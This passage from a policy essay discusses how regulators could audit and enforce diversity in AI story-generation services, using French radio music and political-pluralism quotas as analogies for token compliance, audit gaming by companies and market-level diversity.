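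Auditors of recommendation algorithms have faced this problem for years. They often use "sock puppets", accounts programmed to behave like people, because they can do so without the company's cooperation. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warn that these accounts rest on the auditor's assumptions about how people behave, that some systems may detect them and treat them differently, and that most platforms forbid them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) calls scripted accounts "flat" because their behaviour is predictable, and notes that the range of possible histories is enormous because each user's attributes, choices and past results can influence what comes next. Volunteers give more realistic results but are hard to recruit in large numbers.

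For a service with over a million users, the provider's own records are probably the better source. The provider could let the auditor draw a random sample of delivered stories, with names and other identifying details removed. Removing them would take care, because people write about their families and troubles when they request stories. The auditor could still use sock puppets to check that the records were complete.

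A case from French radio shows why a standard would have to consider whether content reaches people. In June 2026 Arcom served a notice on the public broadcaster Radio France for under-representing the far-right National Rally. Ballard reports in *Respect du pluralisme sur les antennes de l'audiovisuel public* that nearly 60% of the party's speaking time on France Inter in early 2026, and 70% on France Info, fell between midnight and six in the morning. Ballard is a member of parliament for the party, but Electron Libre gives similar figures and quotes the regulator's remark that the audience at those hours is very small. Neither account shows that the scheduling was deliberate. A count of total minutes would have missed the problem, just as a count of the stories a system can write would miss that few users ever receive them.

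### Passing without serving the aim

A company could most easily pass the specimen clause by writing one plot and changing only the names, food and clothes. The readers described in paragraph 3 might accept such a story, since each would see a plausible wedding and might not notice that the Tamil and Yoruba couples had the same quarrel at the same point in the story. A separate check for repeated plots would catch this.

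French radio offers several examples of token compliance. A song counts as French if more than half of its lyrics are in French or a regional language, so adding a few words can make it qualify, and Provendier and Victory gathered that some famous artists know this. Some stations played sixty French songs in a burst early in the morning. The regulator responded by counting only songs that lasted at least two minutes or that stations played in full. Artists stop counting as "new talent" once they have two gold records, but two established artists could become new talent again by recording together.

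The service could also take the easy route of answering each open request with a menu, such as "Would you like a Tamil, Yoruba or classic wedding?", and claim to offer all three. This is better than nothing and suits people who know what they want, but if nearly everyone chose "classic", the stories people read would hardly change. The specimen clause avoids this problem by counting the stories users receive, but that makes the provider responsible for their choices. A fairer rule might count the menu itself as partial compliance, as long as the order of the options varied and each led to a good story.

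If the regulator published its prompts, a company could also train its model to vary its answers to those prompts and keep its usual default for everything else. The auditor should publish the method and some sample prompts, but keep the test prompts secret and replace them regularly. But then an honest company can't check its own result exactly before the audit.

Regulators can improve rules after companies exploit them. In 2016 France changed its quota so that songs played above a certain rate no longer count towards it. A study of four major stations found that they played 23% to 46% more French-language titles afterwards and had almost stopped repeating them very heavily. But because the cap didn't apply to foreign songs, French-language artists in the top ten fell from three to two between 2015 and early 2019, even though French-language titles among the 100 most-played songs rose from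 33 to 46. A cap on repeated plots that applied only to the four listed traditions could similarly leave the white wedding as the only story that everybody knows.

### Diversity across the market

A legislature could try to ensure that people have different products to choose from, rather than regulate each product. A uniform duty can make products more alike. Provendier and Victory report that the French quota forced the station Latina to change its format and play zouk, a Caribbean style, because it needed songs in French. France now has separate quotas for some kinds of station. Those devoted to older music must play 60% French-language songs, while those devoted to discovering music can play as little as 15% if all of these songs are new releases or by new talent.

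*Model Plurality* supports a broad version of this approach, in which models differ in data, architecture and training methods as well as in who builds them. Shur-Ofry doubts that commercial incentives will produce such differences and suggests publicly funded models, by analogy with public broadcasting. The analogy suits culture well because a broadcaster can make programmes in a minority language without every other channel having to do the same, and a public model could do so for stories.

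But a market with many products doesn't guarantee that people encounter much variety. Suppose five services each write from a different tradition. If they have equal numbers of users, the effective number of traditions across the market is 5. If one has 80% of users and the others have 5% each, it is about 2.2. In either case, anyone who uses only one service sees only one tradition. Products from different companies may also be nearly the same, as the models that kept naming the oak were. A market approach would therefore need a separate audit that pools the services' outputs in proportion to their use.

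Rather than leave political views on air to the market, France, almost uniquely in Europe, makes each broadcaster count politicians' speaking time, as reported in Internazionale's *French watchdog orders conservative news channel CNews to comply with pluralism rules* (2026). Counting makes more sense when people watch one channel out of habit, and many people seem to use chatbots in much the same way. For stories, a reasonable compromise would be to put the outcome duty only on the few largest services and use public money, not quotas, to keep distinct smaller ones running.

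### Small and community-built models

The specimen clause would be expensive to audit. If three readers from each of four traditions each read 1,000 stories at four minutes a story, they would need 800 hours. A model could sort the stories first so that people read only the likely candidates, but they would miss some that the model failed to recognise. A company with millions of users could afford either method, but a volunteer group with a Bambara story model could not, even though the group may be adding more to the variety of stories than any quota would.

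The threshold of one million users protects such groups better than an exemption for open models would. Vought doesn't require agencies to apply the US purchasing rules to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check them. A similar blanket exemption from a diversity duty would let some of the biggest companies avoid the duty by running their services on open models they release themselves.

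Many small deployers rent the same few models, so testing each deployer separately would mostly repeat the same work. The developer could test the default once and share the results. A deployer would then need a new test only if it changed the prompt, the training or the personalisation enough to affect the stories. Regulators would need a shortcut like this. France's broadcasting regulator already struggles to check all of the roughly 1,000 radio stations with quotas, even though each station has a playlist it can check.
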